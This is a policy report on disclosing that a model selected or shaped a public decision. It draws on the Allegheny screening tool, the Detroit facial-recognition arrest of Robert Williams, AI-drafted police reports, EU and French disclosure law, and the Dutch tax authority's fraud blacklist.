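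Explanations helped less than one might expect. In Cecil and colleagues' experiments, they raised overall accuracy by less than two points. Nagendran and colleagues found that adding reasons to the AI's recommended dose did not increase its influence, and that doctors who called the reasons useful were no more likely to follow the dose. In the 2023 X-ray study, marks on the image raised the accuracy of physicians who weren't radiologists by about 6%. That study gave only correct advice, so it couldn't show whether a misplaced mark would have misled them. Reasons that staff can check, such as "declared rent differs from last year's", are still worth showing, but an office shouldn't count on them to expose the model's mistakes.

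These findings are also hard to apply to flags, because the participants received advice about the answer, while a flag only suggests where to look. A model whose flags lead to a confirmed error in 20 of 100 cases is five times better than chance at choosing claims to check. But if an investigator reads each flag as "this claim is wrong", that advice is wrong in the other 80 cases. Much of the harm therefore depends on whether the label makes clear that a flag is a reason to check the claim, not a judgment that it is wrong.

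### Trials that changed the score

In two large field trials, staff made real decisions while researchers varied the score or access to it. These trials are easy to confuse with the label experiments, but they did not vary the name of the score's source.

In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2026) worked with a US county's child protection service. Each weekday morning, teams of about five social workers decided which reported families to investigate. The trial covered 4,681 families. For a randomly selected group of them, the team could open a score from 1 to 20 that predicted how likely a child was to be placed in foster care within two years. Teams opened the score in at least 73% of these decisions and were free to ignore it.

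Children in the group with scores had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. The teams investigated more of the children who were being harmed and fewer of those in better health, and did not investigate more families overall. Their notes suggest that, with the score, they did not have to piece together a family's history and could give more attention to the new allegation. They did not simply follow the score, and Grimon and Mills estimate that they did better with it than the score would have done alone.

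This is strong evidence that showing staff a score can protect people. But the conditions were favourable, because the workers had information the model lacked, discussed each case as a group and knew what the score was based on. An investigator working alone through a list of forty claims has few of these advantages.

Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) report the other trial in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* They built two equally accurate models for a selective US university. More than 70% of applicants fell in a different tenth of the ranking depending on which model ranked them. For each of 19,545 applications, the admissions officer saw one model's score, chosen at random. Seeing the more favourable score did not noticeably raise an applicant's chance of admission, even when the two models disagreed widely.

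Lee and colleagues conclude that the officers treated the score as one input among many, but the result would look much the same if the officers had barely considered the score. Either way, the result suggests that an arbitrary difference between two models does not necessarily affect the final decision.

Neither trial tested an origin label. Every officer in the admissions trial saw an algorithm's score, and nobody in the child protection trial saw the same score attributed to a human. Neither trial had a group that saw only the words "selected by a model", and neither tracked what a later colleague did after learning about the score. The cases also reached staff without the model, because somebody had reported the child or the applicant had applied. In the benefits office, the model's flag may be the only reason anyone is reviewing a claim.

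### Showing a score at one step only

Allegheny County in Pennsylvania has taken a middle course since August 2016. Its Allegheny Family Screening Tool scores families reported for possible child neglect. The score estimates how likely the county is to remove a child from the home within two years. Call screeners and their supervisors see it when they decide whether to investigate.

After that, neither the investigator nor any later caseworker sees the score, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024). The county withholds the score so that it won't affect whether staff find maltreatment, open a case or remove a child. The Pittsburgh Post-Gazette reported the same policy in 2017, explaining that the county did not want to bias investigators who might visit the home.

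The policy also made it easier to judge whether the tool worked. Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) reports that after the tool arrived, a larger share of the children whom screeners sent for investigation needed further help, as measured by whether staff opened a case or somebody reported the child again within 60 days. The people who opened cases didn't know the scores, so a high score could not have influenced their decision. If they had known, nobody could tell whether the tool had helped find more children in need or the scores had just led investigators to open more cases.

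Withholding the score from investigators also makes its errors harder to catch. In Allegheny County DHS's *Allegheny County Predictive Risk Modeling Tool Implementation* (2019), 72% of call screeners said that a score occasionally seemed inaccurate. The investigator who visits the family is in the best position to notice such an error, but can't do so without seeing the score. Someone else has to compare the scores with the investigators' findings later, which is possible only if the record keeps both.

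Screeners do seem able to resist some bad scores. Lee and colleagues summarise a study by De-Arteaga and colleagues of child welfare hotline workers whose screens sometimes displayed a wrong estimate of risk. The workers were less likely to follow the recommendation in those cases, even when an override required a supervisor's approval. They could compare the score with the caller's account, as participants in the school board experiments could with the written evaluation. Lee and colleagues also cite work by Cheng and colleagues on the Allegheny screeners, which found that the algorithm alone would have produced a 20% gap between the rates at which Black and white children were selected for investigation. The screeners' decisions reduced the gap to 9%.

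Critics of the tool question whether screeners should have such a score at all. Hiding it from investigators cannot settle that, because a family still gets the visit that the score helped to bring about. The ACLU, a civil liberties organisation, analysed how the tool was built and reported that an alternative method would have made no meaningful difference to its accuracy. It asked the county and the designers to comment on its paper and, by its own account, never received a response. The county has answered other critics. On its web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, Allegheny County DHS says a piece by the writer Virginia Eubanks contains "numerous inaccuracies", and it disputes an article about racial disparity.

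The invented benefits office could copy the arrangement by showing the score to whoever plans the week's checks but not to the investigator, who would still see the label "selected by a model". Without that label, the investigator would have to guess where the case came from.

### Recording a first view before the origin appears

Another way to protect human judgement from the influence of a case's origin is to record the judgement before showing the origin. The investigator opens the rent claim under the neutral heading "selected for a check", reads the file and records a first view, for example "rent plausible, ask for the lease". The software locks that entry and then displays the origin and any score. The investigator can then record a different view, and the software keeps both.

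Psychologists have long used this sequence to measure how far advice moves people. They take an estimate, give advice, take a second estimate and calculate the *weight of advice*:

```
weight = (final estimate - first estimate) / (advice - first estimate)
```

A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. The average weight was 0.32 for advisers whose description suggested low quality, 0.37 for neutral descriptions and 0.48 for high quality. Suppose the investigator first puts the chance of an error at 60% and then reads that staff confirmed an error in 20 of 100 similar cases. At a weight of 0.37, the estimate would fall to about 45%.

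People who have already formed an opinion usually move less than halfway towards the advice they receive. *Advice taking in medical decision making*, a review, calls this *egocentric advice discounting* and describes it as one of the most consistent findings in the field. It would protect an investigator against a bad flag, but it would also reduce the influence of a good one. An investigator who has just written "rent plausible" may stick to that view even when the model is right.

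These studies are only indirect evidence for delayed disclosure. They measure the weight people give to advice by how far they move from a first estimate, so they don't show how the same people would have decided without recording one. After their 2021 experiment, Gaube and colleagues suggested the similar approach of giving AI advice only when a physician asks for it. They noted that physicians normally consult a colleague after looking at a case themselves, whereas software may present its answer first. They didn't test the idea but recommended it for further research.

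The two entries are useful even if decisions don't improve, because they show the office how much the flag matters at this step. If investigators change their view in only 3 of 100 cases after seeing the origin, the label has little influence, but if they change it in 40, nearly always towards the score, the score is determining many of the decisions. These figures can't replace withholding flags at random, because the investigator knew from the start that somebody or something had selected the claim.

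The method is easy to undermine. Staff under pressure will type "no view yet" to reach the next screen, and they will learn to recognise the model's cases if only tip-offs arrive with a letter attached. The method suits decisions that rest on judgement and are hard to reverse, such as stopping a payment. The extra step isn't worth the time for routine requests for a missing document.

### Inspection and task lists

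Many lists involve no suspicion of anyone. A model may select which restaurants to inspect this week or which lifts to service, or set the order in which nurses visit patients. Staff still need to know that a model produced the list, but mainly so that they can tell what the order means and whether they may change it.

| List | Show from the start | Hold back |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit claims with a suspicion flag | Origin, purpose of the check, past accuracy | The score, until the investigator has recorded a first view |
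| Restaurant inspections | That the list combines a model's choices with a random draw | Which restaurants came from which, until the inspector files the report |
| Alerts about patients who are getting worse | Origin, score and reasons | Nothing |
| Repair jobs in order of urgency | What the model predicts, and which jobs staff won't reach | Individual scores, unless staff need them to change the order |

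Restaurant inspections are a good place to mix model-selected and random cases because inspectors use the same checklist everywhere and a routine visit doesn't imply that the owner did anything wrong. If a city inspected eight restaurants selected by the model and two selected at random each day, it would have about 500 random inspections after a year of 250 working days, enough for a useful comparison. Inspectors must still receive any warning that affects their safety or helps them know where to look, such as a report of a gas leak.

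By contrast, a nurse who has minutes to act on a patient alert should see everything at once, including the score, even if the score influences their first opinion.

For a ranked list, one label at the top is more useful than a label on every item. It could read, "Sorted by a model that predicts serious faults. Staff usually reach the first 400 of 500 jobs. You may move a job up." The second sentence matters most because staff usually don't reach the last 100 jobs, and they can move one up only if the screen shows it. In the admissions trial, by contrast, officers could use the scores to decide which applications to read first, but the university never eliminated anyone on the score alone.

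## What to tell reviewers, courts and the people affected

In the fictional benefits office, an appeal reviewer reading the rent claim needs more information than the investigator did. The reviewer needs the original output with its cut-off, a note of what each person added, and enough detail to tell whether the later evidence was independent of the flag.

Independence is the hardest of these to judge. A flag often prompts somebody to look for evidence, and that alone doesn't make the evidence weak. Suppose the investigator asks for the lease because of the score, and it shows a lower rent than the claim form. The lease is good evidence, because an honest claimant's lease would have matched the form. A remark that the claim "looks odd" is much weaker if the investigator had just seen the score. A useful test is whether each piece of evidence would probably look the same if the flag had been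 wrong.

| Later evidence | Would it look the same if the flag were wrong? |
|---|---|
| "High risk", entered by the decision officer | Yes, if the officer only passed on the score |
| No reply to the request for the lease | Quite possibly, since honest claimants also miss letters |
| A lease with a lower rent than the claim form | Very unlikely |
| A witness picks a facial recognition match from a line-up | Often, because the software chose somebody who looks like the culprit |
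| The suspect's DNA at the scene of a burglary | Very unlikely |

### From a facial recognition match to an arrest

In a typical facial recognition search, police take a still from a security video, and software compares the face with a database of photos. An examiner picks one of the similar faces as a lead. A detective then puts that person's photo in a line-up with several others, known as fillers, and shows the line-up to a witness. If the witness picks that person, the detective applies for an arrest warrant.

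The software chose this person because he resembles the face in the video, and the witness who picked him from the line-up may be responding to the same resemblance. The match and the identification may therefore not be independent evidence, though they seem so to the judge. ACLU of Michigan's *Facial Recognition* calls such a line-up "rigged" and attributes every known wrongful arrest from this technology in Detroit to the procedure.

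An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose 50 of 100 leads are right, and witnesses pick the true culprit from a line-up 60% of the time. If the 50 innocent people look no more like the culprit than the fillers do, witnesses might pick them 6% of the time, and 30 of 33 picks (91%) would be right. If the innocent people are lookalikes whom witnesses pick 40% of the time, only 30 of 50 picks (60%) would be right, which is little better than the 50% accuracy of the match alone.

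A judge can allow for this only if the application mentions the match. The Washington Post reported in October 2024 that police in several US states had left facial recognition out of their reports and written instead that they identified a suspect "through investigative means". That phrase hides the match's algorithmic origin, just as "concerns about declared rent" hides the flag's origin in the benefits office.

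### The arrest of Robert Williams

In 2018 a man stole watches from a Shinola shop in Detroit. Facial recognition software wrongly flagged Robert Williams's driving licence photo as a likely match to the man on the shop's video, according to Insurance Journal's *Detroit to Pay $300K to Man Wrongfully Accused of Shoplifting* (2024). A detective put the photo in a line-up and showed it to a security contractor, who picked Williams. The contractor had seen the thief only on the video, and so was comparing the same two images as the software. Police arrested Williams in January 2020 and held him for about 30 hours.

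Williams sued, alleging that the detective had misled the magistrate by leaving facts out of the warrant application, as the ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit* recounts. The city settled in June 2024, before a court ruled on that allegation. It paid $300,000 without admitting liability and changed its police rules. Williams welcomed the safeguards but said he would rather the police did not use the technology at all.

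The new rules are in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024). Police can no longer arrest someone or request a warrant based only on a match and a line-up; they also need reliable evidence independent of both. They need an independent reason to suspect someone before holding a photo line-up, and only people who saw the culprit in person may act as witnesses.

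The rules also require a record of how the case began to stay with it. Two examiners and a supervisor must approve each lead, and police must attach the lead report to any warrant request that names the person. Prosecutors who bring charges get the report even if police used facial recognition only at an early stage. Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024) reports that defence lawyers must be told too.

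The report includes the original still and any edited version, and lists faults such as low light or a partly hidden face. It also gives the date of the matching photo and the number of other photos of the same person in the database. If the database holds five photos of a man and the software picked out only the oldest, a reviewer has a good reason to doubt the match. The report also has to state that any match is false if the culprit has no photo in the database.

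The police department also agreed to audit its earlier cases. Auditors had to find the arrests and warrants that followed a facial recognition lead, look for independent evidence in each, and notify the prosecutor where there was none. They could do this because a police unit had kept a log of search requests since February 2017. The court can enforce the settlement until June 2028.

A warning on the match would have been a much easier remedy, but warnings have a poor record. In a letter to the Maryland State Police, the ACLU of Maryland notes that in most of the known wrongful arrests, police had received such a warning and arrested the person anyway. Metro Times reports that two other people in Detroit were arrested on faulty matches under rules that already treated a match as only a tip. These cases don't prove that warnings are useless, since nobody can count the wrongful arrests that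 warnings prevented, but they suggest that a reviewer should check what the police did after the match, whatever warning came with it.

Courts and legislatures elsewhere have started to require disclosure. In *State v. Arteaga* (2023), a New Jersey appeals court ruled that a man accused of robbery was entitled to details of the software and database that had led police to him. Since October 2024, Maryland has required that defendants be told if police used facial recognition in their case. These rules help after somebody has been charged, while attaching the report to the warrant request, as in Detroit, can prevent the arrest.

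### Police reports that AI has drafted

A model's output can also reach a court as an officer's own account. Draft One, made by the US police supplier Axon, drafts a police report from body-worn camera audio. The draft is in the first person by default, and the officer edits and submits it.

California's SB 524 regulates police reports written with AI. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Law on Law Enforcement Agencies and Artificial Intelligence (SB 524)*. The law, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 524*, requires a report to name every AI program used and to state: "This report was written either fully or in part using artificial intelligence." The officer must sign that the facts are true. The police must keep the first AI draft for as long as they keep the report, along with a record of who used the software and which recordings it drew on.

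The required sentence is the same whether AI wrote one line or the whole report, so a reviewer has to compare the final text with the first draft to find out what the officer added. That makes the duty to keep the draft at least as important as the label. The law doesn't cover how police came to suspect somebody, so a report could include the required sentence and still omit the facial recognition match that started the case.

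When California's legislature was considering the bill, Draft One did not keep first drafts. In July 2025 EFF, a US digital rights group, published an investigation that quoted an Axon product manager as saying "we don't store the original draft and that's by design". He said Axon did not want to create "more disclosure headaches" for its customers and for prosecutors. A colleague compared the drafts to the versions an officer writes and discards in a word processor. EFF rejected the comparison because the officer is their only author, whereas a Draft One report has two sources.

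EFF also found that some police departments could not list their AI-drafted reports. The department in Lafayette, Indiana, replied that it had no way to search for them. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, found more than 3,000 from about four months, because it required a disclosure in each report and could search for the words "draft one". A fixed phrase is a crude label, but it stays in the text when a report is copied from one system to another.

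Axon responded to the criticism by saying that Draft One has safeguards "to make its use visible at every stage", and that these create several layers of accountability. The logs support part of that claim, since they record when an officer requested a draft and signed the acknowledgement. But they don't show which sentences Draft One wrote, which was EFF's main complaint.

Axon has since added a setting that keeps the original draft, which the *Draft One User Guide* (2026) describes. The company announced the setting for December 2025 in response to new legislation. EFF's finding was correct in July 2025 but no longer describes what the software can do. The setting is off by default, and a department that turns it on but ties the drafts to its deletion schedule for recordings could lose the drafts while it still has the report.

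Even a saved first draft doesn't show which details came from the officer. Officers can type or dictate extra details before Draft One writes anything, and the software works them into the text. Axon doesn't store these details, although the log shows that the officer supplied some. If the draft states that a man "made a threatening gesture", a defence lawyer can't tell whether the software inferred this from the audio or the officer supplied it. For the lawyer to find out, the police would have to keep the officer's added details too, which the California law doesn't expressly require.

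Axon offers departments two ways to make officers read the draft. One inserts absurd errors, such as a mention of a spy network of trained squirrels, which the officer has to delete before submitting. The other requires the officer to change between 10% and 40% of the words. Moving words around counts as a change, so an officer can meet this requirement without checking any facts. For a reviewer, a corrected name or time is better evidence of checking than a high percentage of changed words.

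Some prosecutors would rather refuse AI-assisted police reports than sort out who wrote what. The prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, told police it would not accept narratives produced with the help of AI, according to EFF.

### When a score counts as the decision

In European law, a person's rights can depend on whether an automated system only detected something or also made the decision. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. Where it allows them, it generally entitles the person to give their own view, contest the result and have a human step in. An organisation can try to stay outside Article 22 by having a person approve whatever the model produces, or by leaving the final step to another company.

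The EU's Court of Justice dealt with the second arrangement in *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)*, decided on 7 December 2023. A lender had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave the applicant a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a score and that the lender made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to a refusal almost every time.

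The Court's reasoning depends on the score passing from the agency to the lender. If only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, the applicant would have to ask the lender for an explanation, and the lender usually doesn't know how the agency calculated the score. The agency, which does know, would not have to explain it. Treating the score as the decision puts the duty to explain on the organisation that has the information.

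*Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided on 27 February 2025, concerned what such an explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to the customer's data. Providing a complex formula would not be enough, but explaining how far different data would have changed the result could be. If the company considers some of the information a trade secret, it must give that information to the regulator or court, which then decides what the customer may see.

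On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in a case brought by drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for suspected fraud. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the decisions, and a lower court had accepted this in 2021. The appeal court found that Uber had not shown the review to be much more than a symbolic act, and treated the closures as automated decisions. As in the CyberTipline warrant cases, the legal result depended on what a person had actually done, and here the company had to prove it.

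Under these rulings, not every flag counts as a decision. In the invented benefits office, staff confirm an error in only 20 of 100 flagged claims, so the flag doesn't settle the outcome. Being selected for a check also may not be serious enough for Article 22. The position would change if a model also recommended "suspend payment" and officers agreed in 98 of 100 cases after spending a few seconds on each. The agreement alone proves little, because the model may be right, but it is harder to explain how officers could properly review a case in a few seconds.

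An office should not rely on the value "partly automated" in its decision field as proof that an officer reviewed the decision, because a court may still find that the officer contributed nothing. The office's best evidence of a real review is the record of what the officer read, checked and could have changed.

### Duties to tell people

France has one of the oldest general rules on telling people about algorithms. Since September 2017, an individual administrative decision based on an algorithm has had to carry an explicit notice stating the purpose of the processing and the person's right to ask how it works. On request, the authority must explain how far the algorithm contributed to the decision, which data it used, where they came from, and how it weighted them in that person's case. There are exceptions, for example for national security.

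Since July 2020, a fully automated decision without the notice has been void. A decision that a person made with an algorithm's help is not automatically void without it, although the algorithm is easiest to overlook in such decisions. An authority whose model only selects files for checking can also argue that its later decisions are based on the documents rather than the algorithm.

Compliance has been uneven. In November 2024 the Défenseur des droits, France's ombudsman, called for stronger guarantees of transparency in public services that use algorithms. Missing notices are hard to count because a letter without one looks the same as a letter about a decision made without an algorithm, so the recipient has no reason to complain. An inspector would have to start with a list of the algorithms in use and then check the letters that result from them.

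The EU's AI Act adds two duties for the high-risk systems in its Annex III, which covers areas such as employment, education and essential public services. An amendment in July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed one of them:

| Provision | What it requires | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Article 26(11) | An organisation must tell people that it is using a high-risk system to make, or help make, decisions about them | 2 December 2027, postponed from 2 August 2026 |
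| Article 86 | If a decision based on such a system seriously affects somebody, that person can ask for an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | 2 August 2026 |

The amendment postponed the part of the Act that contains Article 26(11). Article 86 is in another part and is not among the exceptions in the amended timetable, which Holistic AI's *Article 113* reproduces. On paper, people therefore have a right to an explanation 16 months before this Act requires anyone to tell them that an AI system was involved in the decision.

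Whether they can use that right yet is less clear. Article 86 applies to high-risk systems, but the rules that classify a system as high-risk are also postponed until December 2027 for Annex III, as Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains. An organisation could argue that no system formally counts as high-risk before then. A claimant could reply that Annex III already lists the systems and that the legislators did not change Article 86. Until a court or regulator settles the point, an office that prepares now to answer such requests takes less risk. The GDPR's rights to information about automated decisions apply in the meantime.

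The rules differ for law enforcement, where Article 26(11) refers to a separate EU directive. That directive lets countries delay or restrict what they tell people in order to protect an investigation.

### How a label changes the recipient's view

Many organisations worry that people will trust a message less if they know AI was involved. Reis, Reis and Kunde tested this in two experiments with 2,280 participants (*Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, 2024). Everyone read the same four answers to patients' questions, on subjects such as giving up smoking and having a colonoscopy. Only the label differed, attributing the answers to a doctor, to AI, or to a doctor working with AI.

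Participants rated answers with either AI label as less reliable and less empathetic than answers labelled as a doctor's, but equally easy to understand. In the second experiment, they were also less willing to follow advice with an AI label. The differences were small, at roughly 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations. At 0.3, a randomly chosen person from the doctor group would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen person from an AI group about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the label had no effect.

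Adding a doctor to the AI label did not improve the ratings, so an office should not expect the words "a member of staff reviewed this" to restore much trust by themselves. A doctor had edited ChatGPT's text for every answer, which made "doctor and AI" the accurate label. Participants who saw that label still trusted the answers less than those who were told that a doctor alone had written them.

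The effect may be weaker outside the laboratory. In the second experiment, Reis and colleagues excluded 137 people, about 9%, who could not correctly name the source at the end, but real letters also reach people who would not remember the source. The label also made no clear difference to how many participants saved a link to the service that had supposedly written the advice. But participants were only imagining somebody else's medical problem, and people may react more strongly to a decision about their own income.

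*The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) also found, across 13 experiments, that people trusted someone less when that person disclosed using AI for their work, and less still when somebody else exposed it. An organisation that stays silent therefore avoids the smaller loss of trust, but risks losing more if somebody exposes its use of AI.

Lower trust can do harm or good, depending largely on the message. A patient who ignores good advice because it is labelled as algorithmic may suffer, but a claimant who reads a suspension letter more sceptically may notice that the office used the wrong address. A fall in trust is therefore a poor general reason to leave out a decision's origin.

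### The case against telling everyone everything

The Detroit settlement requires extensive disclosure to judges and prosecutors but forbids police to tell a line-up witness that they used facial recognition. A witness who knew might pick the person they thought the computer had found. The officer who shows the photos must also not know which one is the suspect. Both rules keep the witness's identification independent of the match, which must still be recorded.

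Too much information can also hide what matters. Cobbe and colleagues distinguish *strategic opacity*, where an organisation deliberately makes information inaccessible, from *inadvertent opacity*, where it does so because it hasn't considered what the reader needs. A claimant who receives 60 pages of model documentation may miss the one sentence about the lease. Cobbe and colleagues also object to making affected people responsible for understanding the models used to judge them, and expect most people to care more about the purpose and outcome of the process than about how the model works.

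Some details would help people avoid detection. If the benefits office published its cut-off and the weight of each indicator, a dishonest claimant could adjust their declared rent to stay below the cut-off. This is a weaker reason to withhold indicators that people can't easily change, such as age or distance to a nursery, and it never justifies hiding that a model made the selection. Tip-offs need a separate exception, because a full account of the selection's origin could identify the neighbour who phoned.

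Most of these problems disappear if the office decides separately what each reader gets:

| Reader | Tell them | Leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Appeal reviewer | The full provenance, including the score, cut-off and checks | Only what the law protects, such as an informant's name |
| Judge asked for a warrant | The match, its weaknesses and the independent evidence | Nothing that could weaken the application |
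| Line-up witness | That the culprit may or may not be in the line-up | The match and the name of the suspect |
| Affected person | That a model selected the case, why the office acted, and how to object | Technical detail, unless the person asks for it |
| General public | Which models the office uses, for what, and how often they are right | Individual cases and exact cut-offs |

The office should normally tell the claimant about the selection when it first asks for the lease, because wrong data are easier to correct before a decision. If early notice would let somebody destroy evidence, the office can delay it, but it should record the reason for the delay and the date it will tell the claimant.

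### Wording for an appeal file and a letter

The summary at the front of an appeal file should separate the model's contribution from the work of each person. For the rent claim, it could read:

> Rent model 3.2 selected claim R-4417 for a check on 3 March. The score was 0.87 and the cut-off was 0.81. Of 100 claims flagged like this last year, staff confirmed an error in 20. Investigator 12 saw that a model had selected the claim, but did not see the score. The investigator asked for the lease on 5 March and had not received it by 19 March. The decision officer read the investigator's summary and suspended the payment. The file records no further check. Only the detection was automated, not the decision. There is no independent evidence that the declared rent is wrong, and it is not known whether the claimant received the request for the lease.

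The entry "none" may embarrass the office, but it keeps the reviewer from counting one score three times. It also shows the reviewer that the appeal depends on the missing letter, not the rent. The entry doesn't make the suspension unlawful, because the office's rule allows a suspension after an unanswered request.

The letter to the claimant can be shorter and should start with what has happened to the money:

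> We have suspended your rent support because we asked for your lease on 5 March and had not received it by 19 March. A computer model selected your claim for a check. The model selects claims that resemble earlier ones with errors. Being selected does not mean you did anything wrong, and nobody had reported you. A member of staff asked for your lease, and another decided to suspend the payment. If you send us the lease, we will review the suspension. If you have already sent it, or never received our request, please tell us. You can also appeal, ask which information about you the model used, and ask us to correct it.

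Every sentence in the letter must be true of the individual case. The office must remove "Nobody had reported you" if there was a tip-off, and it may then have to say less about how the case began. If software stopped the payment, the office must say so and explain how to get a person to look at the case. If the office has lost the record of the case's origin, it should write "We cannot establish how your claim was selected" rather than let the claimant assume that a member of staff noticed something.

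## Protecting the people named in the record

Every record of a flag also contains information about people. In the fictional benefits office, the file on the rent claim lists a claimant's name beside a risk score, and an investigator's number beside everything the investigator did. A flag can harm the claimant if it stays in use after a check has refuted it, or if it reaches colleagues who don't know what it was for. The risk for the investigator is that managers and courts may use the same entries to judge the investigator's work.

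### The Dutch tax authority's fraud blacklist

The Dutch tax authority kept a list called the Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV), roughly "fraud signalling facility", from November 2013 to February 2020. It grew to 542,284 entries about at least 244,273 people and some 30,000 business owners, according to the Dutch data protection authority's investigation report, *Belastingdienst Verwerkingen van persoonsgegevens in de Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV)* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2021).

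Some entries recorded fraud that the tax authority had established, while others recorded an anonymous tip, a police report, or a municipality's request for financial information about somebody on welfare. About 1,500 concerned victims of fraud. A large share came from software, because until early 2018 staff ran selection rules over income tax returns and used a spreadsheet to upload in bulk every return the rules selected.

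The form had a box marked "fraud", which staff ticked by default for these uploads. One employee said about 80% of the checks led to a correction, usually because people couldn't prove an expense. The employee conceded that an incorrect return is not necessarily fraud, but said the team had assumed nothing would be done with the tick. By that estimate, about one in five of these people had filed a return that needed no correction, yet the list marked them as fraudsters. The part of the list that held these uploads and some other entries contained 386,475 cases, of which 46.9%, or about 181,000, had the tick.

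A later check could clear somebody without changing their entry on the list. Three directorates added entries, and two of them didn't normally record what their investigations found. The third, the benefits department, recorded results but sometimes ticked "fraud" before the investigation was complete.

Most entries on the list had a field for their source, which should have shown whether they came from a selection rule. But about 100,000 entries that staff had copied from older software had no traceable origin, and staff had entered "other" as the source of many newer ones. By early 2022 the tax authority had written to tell about 200,000 people that they had been on the list. Only about half had learned why, according to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2022), the decision that fined the tax authority.

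### How the entries spread

About 560 employees had access to the list at the end of 2013, and more than 5,000 by May 2019. A security official told the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens that managers had probably treated it much like Word, as a basic tool everyone should have. When the tax authority checked who needed access, it cut the number to about 1,300, but it enforced the cut only by changing the web address from "fsv" to "fsv2" and sending the new address to those employees. It never withdrew the other permissions, and 5,123 accounts were still active on the day the list closed.

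Counter staff could see whether a person was on the list, but not why. Although withholding the reason exposed less personal data, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens concluded that it made stigma more likely, because a bare "yes" from a fraud list gives a victim, a welfare recipient and a convicted fraudster the same label. An employee who is allowed to see that a flag exists should also see what kind of flag it is and whether anybody has confirmed it.

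The limits on access also did not apply to copies. In the list's last year, staff exported data from it an average of 3.4 times per working day. Each export contained every field, including a notes field that could hold two pages of text and that contained medical details in around 18,500 entries. One analyst without access to the list could search a spreadsheet with all the benefits department's entries since 2016. The software logged which screen an employee had opened but not whose entry was on it, so nobody could later find out who had looked up whom.

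PwC found that the effects were largest when an entry left the directorate that had made it, according to a letter from the Staatssecretaris van Financiën (January 2022). One tick meant possible fraud to the people who entered it, but the debt collection department could read it as proven fraud. Because of that tick, people very probably lost the chance of a payment plan or debt settlement.

The tax authority also used the list in 2013 to supply some of the data for the risk model for benefits, including childcare benefit, and being on the list counted as a risk indicator in three models for VAT returns. One suspicion could therefore count twice, because a selection rule could put a business owner on the list and the listing could then help another model to flag the same person.

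The data seems to have spread much less outside the tax authority. The Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2022) told parliament in September 2022 that PwC had searched about 300,000 emails and found 536 disclosures to third parties. Four of those emails contained lists with 11,211 citizen service numbers in total, and the other 532 concerned 851 people. One list had gone to an employee's private email address and two to a consultancy. In a June 2023 letter, the Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2023) gave a lower total of about 300 disclosures concerning 510 people. The recipients reported finding no consequences and confirmed that they would delete the data. The junior minister saw no remaining way to find out what staff had passed on by phone.

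### What it cost the people listed

The same letter sorts the people on the list by what happened to them:

| Group | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Suffered an effect of the listing | 17,337 | 6% |
| Had a setback, such as a corrected tax return, that the tax authority attributes to other causes | 113,298 | 42% |
| No effect found | 136,598 | 51% |

More than 10,000 people in the first group had spent too long under intensive supervision, many of them over six years. The tax authority had wrongly refused 3,837 people a payment plan or a debt waiver. Another 3,263 had lost some or all of a benefit, and the tax authority counted them as affected because it could find no report explaining the loss. That is a sensible rule for any office, since the person affected can't be expected to fill a gap in the office's records.

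People who stayed under supervision too long were to receive €375, or €750 if their entry contained sensitive data such as health or criminal records. The 6% figure needs some caution because the tax authority did the sorting itself, from records that were often incomplete, and "no effect found" doesn't account for an employee who treated somebody with more suspicion.

In April 2022 the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens fined the finance minister, who is legally responsible for the tax authority, €3.7 million:

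| Violation | Fine |
|---|---|
| No legal basis for the list | €1,000,000 |
| No specific purpose defined in advance | €750,000 |
| Wrong and outdated entries | €750,000 |
| Poor control of access and logs | €500,000 |
| Asked the internal privacy officer for advice over a year late | €450,000 |
| Kept data too long | €250,000 |

The minister accepted the findings. The largest penalty was for keeping the list at all, so accurate labels and prompt deletion would have reduced the harm but could not have made the list lawful. An office should therefore establish whether, and for what purpose, it may keep a record of flags before designing the fields.

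### Does revealing a flag's origin help people evade the next one?

People on the list didn't know about it, and even a formal request for their data would not have revealed it. Organisations often defend this kind of secrecy by arguing that people who learn how they were flagged will avoid being flagged again.

The tax authority's letters do not fit that argument well. When a selection rule had singled out an individual's return, the authority sent a standard letter that asked for documents without mentioning the rule. When it suspected a tax preparer of inventing deductions for many clients, it told each client so, although the organiser of such a scheme could make more use of a warning than a lone taxpayer could. Staff kept tip-offs secret for a different reason, to protect the informant.

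People sometimes evade a system when they know what it measures. *Accountability Capture*, a 2025 study by Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, describes companies that count how often employees tap their card at the office door. Some employees learned to tap in and leave again, a habit known as "coffee badging". To do this, they had to know what the system counted and what was enough to satisfy it. Knowing only that software checked attendance would not have shown them how to get round it. Amazon responded by measuring something harder to fake, counting only visits of at least two hours. The example doesn't show how common such evasion is.

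A claimant at the benefits office learns more from the request for the lease than from the words "selected by a model", and the office can't check the rent without making that request.

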